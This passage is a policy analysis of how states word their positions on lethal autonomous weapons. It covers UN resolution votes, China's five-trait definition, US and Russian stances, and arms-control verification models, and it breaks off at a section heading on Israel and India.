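The UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) contains the full wording of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. It has four operative paragraphs, the part in which the Assembly acts rather than comments:

1. The Assembly underlines that the subject needs "a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach" and encourages states to hold further exchanges.
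2. It stresses the urgent need to deal with the matter within the aims of the CCW, and to bring more states into that convention.
3. It calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations".
4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the following year.

A state could vote yes without answering any of the four questions that make up a full position. The resolution does not define an autonomous weapon. It does not use the phrase "human control"; its preamble refers instead to "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". On bans, the Assembly only reaffirmed existing law, under which nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. It noted the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty with two tiers without endorsing it. Even the third paragraph does not specify what the future negotiations would produce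 or when they would start.

That paragraph also places no burden on at least 36 of the states that voted for it, because 164 states voted yes and the CCW has only 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and regretted that it encouraged further exchanges without specifying their form.

States can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, and these reveal a little more. In the Assembly, Reaching Critical Will's tally has the third paragraph, on a step towards negotiations, passing by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions, and the whole resolution passing by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Most of the difference of 26 yes votes is due to attendance, because 20 fewer states took part in the paragraph vote. The first paragraph, on further exchanges, is a fairer comparison because the same number of states voted on it as on the third. It passed by 147 to 0, with 10 abstentions.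 By that measure, about nine governments supported further exchanges but would not endorse a step towards negotiations. Four states voted against the fourth paragraph, on discussing the subject again the next year.

Paragraph votes also make a no vote harder to interpret. In 2023 five states, including Russia, opposed the resolution in committee. But no state voted against its two main operative paragraphs, which stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General for a report.

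That year's vote also split the United States and Russia, although they largely agreed. Both opposed a binding treaty. The American delegate said her country would not support a parallel process that undermined the GGE's central place, and the Russian delegate said the GGE was the only ideal forum. The United States voted yes and Russia voted no, mainly because they disagreed about whether this text threatened the arrangement they both preferred.

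States' actions after voting also help show what their votes meant. In December 2023, 152 states voted to ask the Secretary-General to collect national views. According to Human Rights Watch, his report drew on submissions from a little over 73 countries, so at least half of the states that had asked for views did not send any. In 2024, 166 states voted to hold consultations in New York, and 96 attended. Some of the absent states may have lacked staff or money, but their votes are hardly evidence of a developed position.

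Sponsorship is a stronger signal than a vote, because a sponsor puts its name to the text before anyone knows the result. Austria had 42 co-sponsors in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 30 in 2025. The 2025 list includes Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, the Philippines and Switzerland, but not Britain, France, Japan, South Korea or Türkiye. It also omits Germany and the Netherlands, which favour a two-tier approach.

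Support for negotiating from the rolling text has grown, while the annual General Assembly vote has barely changed. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in Geneva for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, more than 70 took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. Over roughly the same period, yes votes in the General Assembly committee went from 156 to 163. The growth in support mattered a good deal in Geneva, though even the statement for the 42 did not specify that the instrument should be binding.

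At the review conference in November 2026, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Three weeks earlier, 163 had voted for the resolution in New York. Some of the more than sixty additional states are outside the CCW and had no say at the conference. The others supported the resolution but not a binding ban, and their votes don't show whether they oppose one, are undecided, or prefer not to say.

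## How do official texts keep a position open?

A vote reveals little about a government's views, partly because another state usually wrote the text. A government chooses the words in its own papers and speeches, so it is responsible for any gaps in them. Five kinds of wording recur in official texts on autonomous weapons.

| Wording | Example | What the state stays free to do |
|---|---|---|
| A definition so narrow that little falls under it | China's five traits, 2018 and 2022 | Build and use almost any autonomous weapon |
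| Support that waits on unstated conditions | China on a treaty "when conditions are ripe", 2024 | Decide for itself when to negotiate, if ever |
| A ban on use but not on development | China, April 2018 | Design, make, test and stockpile the weapon |
| "Existing law is enough" | Russia, September 2026 | Interpret the law for itself, one weapon at a time |
| "Without prejudging" the outcome | The European Union, 2019 | Accept a treaty, a declaration or nothing |

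### Wording that whole groups share

In March 2019 the European Union gave the GGE a statement with "Without Prejudging Policy Outcomes" in its title (listed in Lewis, 2020, *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views*). The group later used the same formula in its work on elements of an instrument. Peru's delegate repeated it when he welcomed the result in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

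The formula lets governments discuss the content of rules for years without discussing their legal force. Like other shared wording in Geneva, it also allows a government that has already decided against a treaty to avoid saying so.

The parties achieved much the same effect in December 2021 without the phrase. They told the GGE to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", taking into account the example of existing protocols, and "other options". The existing protocols are binding, but the group could take their example into account and still do something else. Experts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* thought the wording gave the group no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure. The November 2026 mandate has the same gap.

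Since 2019 the whole GGE has agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That doesn't mean the law is sufficient, but a speaker can easily move from the first claim to the second, and the argument from existing law depends on this. Russia's delegate made the second claim in September 2026, when he said through an interpreter that the solution to problems with conventional weapons "lies purely in full compliance with the existing provisions" of the CCW, its protocols and humanitarian law. He then said that Russia was ready to continue discussing autonomous weapons.

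This comes close to an open refusal. Russia's view of how existing law applies to a machine remains unclear. The law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause them excessive harm, but it does not limit how long or how widely a munition may search for a target. A state that relies on existing law alone decides these matters itself and need not publish its decisions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, obliges its parties to review new weapons. China is a party but reveals very little about its reviews, according to Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He finds other major powers similarly reticent about the autonomous weapons they are building.

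### China's texts, 2016 to 2026

China itself once made a good case against relying on existing law. In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (December 2016), it doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not judge whether an attack was proportionate, and expected trouble in holding anyone accountable. It argued that national reviews of new weapons could not settle these concerns because they vary from state to state and are not legally binding. China therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of such weapons, like the one on blinding lasers, to "fill the legal gap".

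China did not say which weapons the protocol would cover. It wanted a strict definition, and agreeing on one was the "precondition" for everything else. It dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague.

China supplied its own definition in a paper of April 2018. As Kania reports, the paper gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

1. Lethality.
2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
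3. Impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond what humans expect.

The Chinese military understood such weapons much more broadly. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which Kania quotes, described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that can distinguish its targets lacks the fourth characteristic on the diplomats' list.

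The 2018 paper also dropped support for a protocol and called only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. A European Union text used a similar phrase in its title a year later, but to keep all policy options open rather than to protect a technology.

On 13 April 2018, a few days after this paper, China called for a protocol banning the weapons. When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said it supported a ban on use but not on development or production, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), a record of the session by the coordinator of the campaign for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China that day as one of four new countries on its list of those calling for a ban, which had grown to 26.

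The ban China described would have let it develop, manufacture and store the weapons, so its promise would have mattered only once a war had started and the weapons were ready. Under the definition from the same month, the promise also covered very few weapons. Anyone who saw only the list would have grouped China with Austria, which wanted the CCW to start negotiating a binding instrument that year.

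At the next review conference, in December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper on military AI in general. The South China Morning Post reported that he urged great powers in particular to "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". The Next Web (2021) pointed out that the paper did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves.

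China gave the fullest account of its position in August 2022, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It repeated the five traits from the 2018 list almost word for word, but now they described only the unacceptable class. A weapon that lacked one trait did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 list, so the GGE had no reason to discuss it, but under the 2022 scheme it could still be an autonomous weapon that needed some regulation. China also brought back the blinding lasers protocol as a model, but said only that states "could consider" following it.

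The details of China's scheme weakened part of what it offered. China proposed a ban only for weapons with "all of the five characteristics", but introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to". Because a weapon would need every trait on the list to be banned, adding traits would narrow the ban. For the acceptable class, China wanted countries to decide on their own measures according to their national situation, although in 2016 it had objected to national reviews because they differed from country to country.

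Two Chinese speeches in New York then made support for a treaty conditional. In October 2024, China said in its *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* that it was necessary to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The English version of the next year's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* had "mature" instead of "ripe". The Chinese version has 条件成熟, which can be translated either way, so the change in wording is probably not significant.

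The 2025 speech set a precondition, but its wording differs between English and Chinese. In English, states "should seek consensus" on working characterisations and the scope of regulation. In Chinese, they should first reach agreement (达成一致) on issues such as these. The Chinese condition is harder to meet because states can seek consensus without reaching it, and because the list of issues is open-ended. The CCW also decides by consensus, so China has a say in whether the parties have agreed.

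China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November and written for that month's annual meeting of the CCW parties, does not mention a binding instrument, ripe conditions or the five traits. China said it supported the GGE in continuing its discussions under its mandate, "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". It named its papers on military AI and AI ethics as examples of its contributions, but not its 2022 paper.

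This omission could be accidental, because most of the paper is about the convention in general, mine clearance and finance, but the October speech was just as general and still included the sentence on a treaty. The omission also does not mean that China had abandoned its definition, since Mako found the five-trait threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions.

| Date | Text | On a binding instrument |
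|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Position paper, Geneva | Supports a protocol on use |
| April 2018 | Position paper, Geneva | No support expressed |
| 13 April 2018 | Speech, Geneva | Wants a protocol banning use |
| August 2022 | Working paper, Geneva | States could consider one for weapons with all five traits |
| October 2024 | Speech, New York | Necessary "when conditions are ripe" |
| October 2025 | Speech, New York | Supports negotiating "when the conditions are mature" |
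| November 2025 | Working paper, Geneva | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Speech, Geneva | Favours new rules, form not specified |

Of four Chinese texts since 2024, the two that refer to a binding treaty come from New York, where the First Committee cannot open CCW negotiations. The other two come from Geneva, where the CCW parties can. Four texts are too few to establish a pattern, but it is worth checking whether China's 2027 statements show the same difference.

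### One munition and five traits

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an operator marks out an area of ten kilometres by ten, loads images of tanks and air-defence radars, and launches one. The munition chooses a target and dives on it without asking for approval. The operator can call it back until the dive begins.

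By the ICRC's definition this is an autonomous weapon. Against China's 2022 list, it does as follows:

- It is lethal, since it carries a warhead.
- It is not autonomous in the required sense. The operator keeps some control throughout the flight, even if he never uses it.
- The operator can stop it.
- It does not kill regardless of target, because it looks only for tanks and radars. It may mistake a tractor for a tank, but the trait describes a weapon that makes no distinction, not one that makes mistakes.
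- It does not evolve, because its software stays the same during the flight.

The munition has only one of the five traits, so the ban does not cover it. China would probably class it as acceptable, since such weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" if humans can suspend them at any time. The only doubt is whether a human could still suspend it in the last seconds of its dive.

Making the munition more dangerous does not change the result. Without the recall link, it has three traits if the "task" begins at launch. (If the task begins with the human's order to launch, no weapon could have the second trait.) If the munition also learns in flight in ways its designers did not expect, it has four. An old-fashioned anti-personnel mine, which other treaties already restrict, also has four, because it kills whoever steps on it but does not learn.

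| | Recallable munition | No recall | No recall, and learns | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout the task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No | Yes |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Ban applies if all five are needed (China, 2022)* | No | No | No | No |
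| *Ban applies if any one is enough* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Ban applies if lethal, uncontrolled and one more* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If any one trait were enough, the ban would cover the recallable munition only because it is lethal. It would also cover a rifle, so nobody would propose that rule. A more sensible rule, in the last row, would ban a lethal weapon that acts without human control and has at least one of the other three traits. The recallable munition would still be legal, but its owner would have to keep it recallable. If enemy jamming cut the link, the munition would break the rule if it kept hunting but not if it turned back. Under the Chinese rule, neither the jamming nor the design would change whether the munition is legal.

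A ban on weapons with all five traits would add almost nothing to the law, mainly because of the fourth trait, attacking regardless of target. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and no army wants one because it would kill the army's own soldiers.

The munition without a recall link also falls outside both of China's categories. It lacks two of the traits required to count as unacceptable, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's proposal to prohibit the first class and regulate the second therefore doesn't cover it. Mako reads the Chinese position as allowing any weapon that lacks at least one of the traits, as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. He thinks this amounts to letting a person supervise the weapon without approving each target.

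### An American text and one that India accepted

The United States uses fewer of these devices. At the same September 2026 meeting where Russia spoke, the US delegate praised the GGE for advancing states' thinking about "how existing international humanitarian law applies" to autonomous weapons. He did not claim that existing law was enough. He wanted the review conference to adopt a mandate that "carries forward and builds upon" the group's work, but did not say whether the mandate should provide for negotiations or whether the result should be binding.

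Read alone, the speech could have come from a government open to a treaty. But the United States had explicitly rejected new international law on these weapons in April 2018, as Wareham recorded. On the first day of the November conference, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Washington would probably oppose talks on a binding treaty. Diplomats who knew this record could not have mistaken the speech for an offer, so it was a polite refusal. China's texts, by contrast, open with agreement, such as support for a ban or a treaty, and then limit it in the definition or a subordinate clause.

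India, like the United States, joined the consensus on the December 2021 mandate without having to draft a national position. The mandate contains nothing like China's five traits and no promise of a later treaty. Its phrases "possible measures" and "other options" commit neither government to binding rules or to the view that existing law is enough. A party can rely on the group's wording instead of stating its own position.

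India also influenced the group's early vocabulary, since its ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the group in 2018. His summary of the April session set out three paths: new international law, politically binding measures, and transparency under existing law. He was writing for the whole group, so the list is not evidence of what India wanted. India's no vote and later abstention in the General Assembly are better evidence, and nothing in the wording of the 2021 mandate suggested either.

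### Could it be sincere drafting?

A narrow ban is easier to agree on than a broad one. China made this argument in 2022, warning that a wider discussion brings up more disagreements and makes any outcome harder to reach. The blinding lasers protocol, China's model since 2016, is also narrow. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development, and armies kept their laser rangefinders. A proposal to ban only use is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem.

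The timing of the 2018 list also has an ordinary explanation. The GGE's chair had asked states to submit papers before the April session, which had definitions on its agenda, and China was one of several states that did. The chair found four different approaches to defining the weapons among the delegations.

The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some Chinese delegates. The delegates did not think the definition was narrow, because they expected technology to make weapons with no human oversight possible soon, especially in countries such as the United States. This answers the complaint that no such weapon exists yet, since states also banned blinding lasers before they were in use. It doesn't explain why a weapon should also have to kill indiscriminately before states ban it. A country that feared American weapons without human oversight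 would have good reason to ban accurate ones too.

Conditions can also be sincere. States can't sensibly negotiate a ban before they know what they are banning, and many treaty talks begin with definitions.

One way to judge a government's sincerity is to see whether it later defines the terms it left vague. In 2022 China encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, the two traits that are hardest to measure. In March 2026, Mako found no new working papers and no shift in rhetoric in that year's GGE consultations. A government that wanted such criteria could have used those years to propose, for example, how long a weapon may operate without contact before it counts as uncontrolled.

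When a government's condition for negotiating is nearly met, it can also keep its position open by not saying what is still missing. In October 2025 China wanted agreement on working characterizations and scope before negotiations. In September 2026 the GGE, with China taking part, adopted a working characterization and a set of prohibitions by consensus. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, China's delegate favoured new rules on emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work" based on the group's report. He did not say whether conditions were now ripe, or what was still missing. China could fairly answer that the characterization is provisional and that delegates had only five minutes each. But in the same time, Sri Lanka's delegate asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument and named the weapons it should prohibit.

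China has been fairly precise since 2018 about the five traits in its narrow definition, and anyone who reads the list can work out how little it would ban. The headline that China supports a ban is misleading. Kania suggests that China may want to keep its freedom to develop such weapons while publicly siding with supporters of a ban. No comparable text lets a reader work out when China would consider conditions ripe, so this omission is better evidence of strategic ambiguity than the definition. When the GGE starts drafting, any delegation can ask China which conditions are still unmet.

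## Why do the leading military powers avoid binding themselves?

China supports binding rules on autonomous weapons, on conditions it has not spelled out. The United States, Russia, India and Israel resist such rules. All five develop weapons that strict rules might restrict, which gives them a motive to avoid binding themselves, but states have agreed to limit useful weapons before. Arming is also expensive. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), and two rivals could often reach the same outcome by agreement and save the money.

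A government might stay out of a treaty because it is waiting to see what the technology can do, because it expects rivals to cheat, or because it thinks nobody could check compliance without exposing its secrets. It could give any of these reasons openly. Explaining why some governments are vague instead also requires looking at how an open refusal would harm them.

### Waiting for the technology to settle

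Armed forces, like everyone else, are still finding out which autonomous weapons will matter most in war. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

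Waiting to sign a treaty is a worse bet than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signing now is worth 4 to each of two rivals. If they don't sign, an arms race will be worth 10 to the side whose machines turn out better and −10 to the other. With even chances, waiting is worth 0, because whichever side gets ahead will no longer want to sign. A government that assumes it could still sign if it fell behind would wrongly value waiting at 7. Waiting beats signing only for a government that puts its chance of coming out ahead above 70 per cent, and both rivals can believe this of themselves even though they can't both be right.

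*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control, gives two more reasons to doubt that uncertainty explains much. Negotiators can write flexible treaties that allow for surprises, and states have also failed to limit weapons they understood well. Uncertainty probably matters most to governments that expect to lead.

### The price of being cheated, and of refusing

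Suppose two rivals can sign a treaty that limits autonomous weapons. If both comply, each gains 10. If one complies while the other secretly arms, the complying state loses 20. Without a treaty, both arm and each gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, a state that signs and complies can expect to gain 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply would expect to lose 5 by signing, so it stays out.

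If inspectors would catch the rival early enough to cut the loss from 20 to 5, the threshold falls to 1/3 and the same government would sign. But inspectors may also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Suppose the inspected state loses 6 from this exposure, whether or not the rival complies. The threshold then rises to 11/15, which is higher than without inspections. With these numbers, inspections help only if the inspected state loses less than 5 from the secrets they expose.

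| Treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | −20 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Checks that reveal only cheating | 10 | −5 | 1/3 (33%) |
| Checks that also expose secrets | 4 | −11 | 11/15 (73%) |

A government that will not sign still has to respond, and it will answer vaguely if an open refusal carries a penalty of 2, in criticism and lost goodwill, and a vague answer carries a penalty of 0.5. Being able to stay vague also keeps a few governments from signing. With no checks, a government that had to either sign or refuse openly would sign once *p* passed 60 per cent, while one that could stay vague would hold out until 65 per cent.

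The harm from an open refusal differs between states and changes over time. A government that already expects criticism, or doesn't mind it, may lose almost nothing by refusing openly, and then it has no reason to be vague.

### When checking gives too much away

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot explain the lack of agreements by itself, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, state A rewards state B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. B complies if

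δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period (λ) times B's gain from having the weapon rather than being caught (*G*), minus the programme's cost (*k*). The left side is what B risks losing, which is the value the deal creates (*S*) times the chance that A finds out. A finds out if the programme succeeds, because B then reveals its new weapon, or if A detects an unfinished programme, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

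The faster a state can arm, the better the checks must be. For example, with no discounting and with *S* at 20, *G* at 50 and *k* at 2, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter B if a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 40 per cent, A needs an 83 per cent chance of detection. A state with a large fleet of remotely piloted drones might need little more than new software to make them autonomous, so it could cheat quickly.

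Inspections meant to detect cheating may also reveal things that would help a rival in a war or an arms race. A state can therefore safely open up only to the point where its rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the rival needs more openness than that to be sure the state is complying, no deal works for both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They show that if inspections revealed only cheating, a state could always open up enough to reassure its rival, and a deal would always be possible, even for a decisive weapon.

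Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could see the work. They did not limit aircraft, because factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its war stocks were.

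In the 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At the one production plant that American inspectors could monitor, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

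Iraq is the most relevant case because it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had used earlier inspection teams to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, by contrast, Saddam kept up doubt because the truth would embolden his enemies. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, say no evidence supports the usual version of that account, in which he was trying to deter Iran. If so, Saddam was unclear about his weapons mainly because he wanted to hide how he was protected.

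Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the settings for their variety, so that share doesn't show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement.

### Why software is harder to check than battleships

Vaynman and Volpe extended the theory to 24 weapons technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much checking a treaty needs. They also asked how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how much inspectors would learn by accident.

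| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed on limits | Warships: states agreed on limits, without inspectors |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: states agreed on limits, with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons: states agreed on no limits |

Modern drones fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" because civilian models are cheap, common and similar to military ones. To verify a limit on armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian factories, where they might learn how many military drones a country could build in wartime. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite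 can also wreck one. The Americans could not prove that they would never use it as a weapon.

Only five of the 24 technologies fall into the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty in favour of their theory because states cannot properly verify compliance. But it also shows that states sometimes sign bans they cannot check. The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either.

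Vaynman and Volpe expect that countries will be unable to agree on limits for military AI, because the signs of military use will lie deep in the software and governments will not show one another their algorithms. They did not test this forecast on AI, since their data cover only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them.

Autonomous weapons are also difficult to inspect. Some drones can work with or without an operator's approval, so their owner could switch programs after the inspectors leave.

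A treaty on AI in weapons that relied on inspecting producers would have to open many Chinese companies to foreigners. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership, though some may have hidden ties to the state. The armed forces have also sought ordinary commercial products, such as DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

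Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behaviour, whose effects others can see, than possession. For autonomous weapons, even that is difficult. After reports that Kargu-2 drones had hunted down fighters in Libya, the Turkish manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. An attack looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose the target, and Bode, Huelss and colleagues note in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (2023) that it is hard to verify whether the drones were operating autonomously.

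These difficulties are good reasons to refuse a treaty that depends on trust. They do not explain why a state would refuse a text that creates no obligations, since there is nothing in it to cheat on. Nor do they explain vagueness, because a government worried about cheating could say it would sign a treaty with proper checks.

### The United States: flexible terms, then an open no

Before its 2025 reversal, the United States gave reasons that suggest it wanted to keep its options open more than it feared cheating. In 2012 the Pentagon ordered commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2018 the US delegation in Geneva called this "a flexible term" and cited existing American air defence systems as examples of how humans and machines should work together. Bode and colleagues conclude that Washington was trying to shape the international debate without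 restricting its own weapons.

The United States had a lot to protect when the CCW talks began in 2014. That November, its defence secretary announced a plan to keep the country's military lead through new technology, including autonomous systems. Bode and colleagues describe the United States as the largest spender on technologies associated with autonomous weapons.

In its submission for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, quoted by the Lieber Institute, the United States wrote that humanitarian law "does not prohibit the use of autonomy in weapon systems". In the submissions the institute quotes, the American and Russian governments both object to new legal limits as such, and neither argues that others would cheat. Governments may prefer not to accuse rivals in a public document, so the omission is only weak evidence about their private fears.

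The United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions in 2025 without changing its view of a binding treaty, probably because it expected less diplomatic harm from refusing openly. A government that opposes a treaty has reason to vote yes on a harmless resolution, unless an open refusal would do it less harm than a vague answer. American votes on unrelated subjects hardened at the same time, which is consistent with a government that no longer minded isolation. But the votes would look the same if it had come to see defiance of the UN as a benefit in itself. Or the 2025 text, which mentioned future negotiations, may have gone further than Washington would accept.

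In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries. The American change of government in 2025 had the opposite effect on AI arms control. But the American delegate in Geneva still praised the expert group in September 2026, so refusal may still have diplomatic consequences there.

### Russia: where "ambiguity" is the wrong word

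Russia told the Secretary-General that there were "currently no convincing grounds" for new limits on autonomous weapons. It prefers that each state review its own weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and it stresses that the article leaves the method of review to the state. It rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". These positions show that Russia does not want a treaty, and it has voted accordingly every year.

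Russia also tends to explain its positions. In November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that planning for a special General Assembly session on disarmament was premature, and blamed Western states for the lack of new agreements, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025). He said Russia would abstain on one paragraph and then join the consensus on the whole text.

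Bode and colleagues attribute the Russian position to two motives. Russia wants as much freedom as possible to modernise its forces, and its leaders see the country as a great power that others should not constrain. Open refusal also became easier after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it already faced severe criticism and the additional criticism for blocking rules on drones was probably small by comparison.

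Russia's position on a treaty is clear, but its contradictory statements about autonomous weapons leave its capabilities unclear. Its diplomats have called these weapons a phenomenon of the future, too undefined to regulate, but have also cited experience with existing systems as proof that autonomy makes attacks more precise. In 2022 the head of a new AI department in the defence ministry claimed that almost all of Russia's high-precision weapons used AI, but outside observers found little use of AI or autonomy in its invasion of Ukraine.

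One Russian statement on human control is ambiguous. Russia told the Secretary-General that "a human operator or an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation, but it did not say whether a person must be in charge of that upper-level system at the time. If no person is required, one machine could supervise another, and Russia might still describe the arrangement as human control.

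Bode and colleagues doubt that Russia would keep a treaty even if it joined, because of its record of breaking agreements. A state that sees Russia as its main rival might therefore put the chance of Russian compliance far below 2/3, and would then have little reason to accept a treaty without verification.

### China: a ban that would bind neither side

China says it is worried about the United States. In 2021 it warned that technologically advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". Bode and colleagues write that many Chinese analysts have seen the United States as the leader in military AI and robotics, and suggest that a ban could help China keep its adversaries in check.

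China's own definition of the weapons to be banned is so narrow that the ban would leave almost all American weapons alone. If Beijing mainly wanted to restrain Washington, it should have proposed a broader ban. It may value the diplomatic advantage of appearing more willing than the United States to accept a ban, even if the ban changes nothing. Bode and colleagues, who observed the Geneva meetings, saw no clear sense of urgency about a treaty in the Chinese delegation.

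Another possibility is that different parts of the Chinese state want different things. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy. If these practices pull the country's position in different directions, the ambiguity need not be deliberate.

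China's definition has been stable since 2018, which suggests that its ambiguity is not just confusion. But rival institutions within the government might also have settled on a fixed formula that each could accept, because it let the diplomats keep supporting a ban and the armed forces keep their programmes. To other countries, this constructive ambiguity would look just like strategic ambiguity, and only internal documents could show which it is.

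The procurement records show more clearly what the armed forces want. Probasco and colleagues describe one request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles, and another for a system that would automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. The armed forces consider decision-support AI especially important because they think it can make up for weaknesses in their officer corps. A military that doubts its officers has a stronger reason than most to move decisions to machines, and so to resist strict rules on human control.

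This evidence is limited because Probasco and colleagues largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later work and found no requests for major weapons systems. More direct evidence comes from The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which reports that the Chinese military is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles and for finding targets, and that its September 2025 parade featured autonomous combat aircraft. Researchers linked to the military have also studied lethal autonomous drone swarms for fighting in cities, according to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*.

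The ban that China has offered is narrow enough to allow such programmes. An open refusal would also hurt China more than Russia, because campaigners have counted China among the supporters of a ban since 2018, and it would lose that credit. Its conditional support requires little of it and leaves its armed forces free to experiment.

Probasco and colleagues think Washington and Beijing are unlikely to make binding commitments on AI that supports military decisions. They recommend that the two governments keep talking anyway, because talks might produce minimum technical standards.

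### Israel and India

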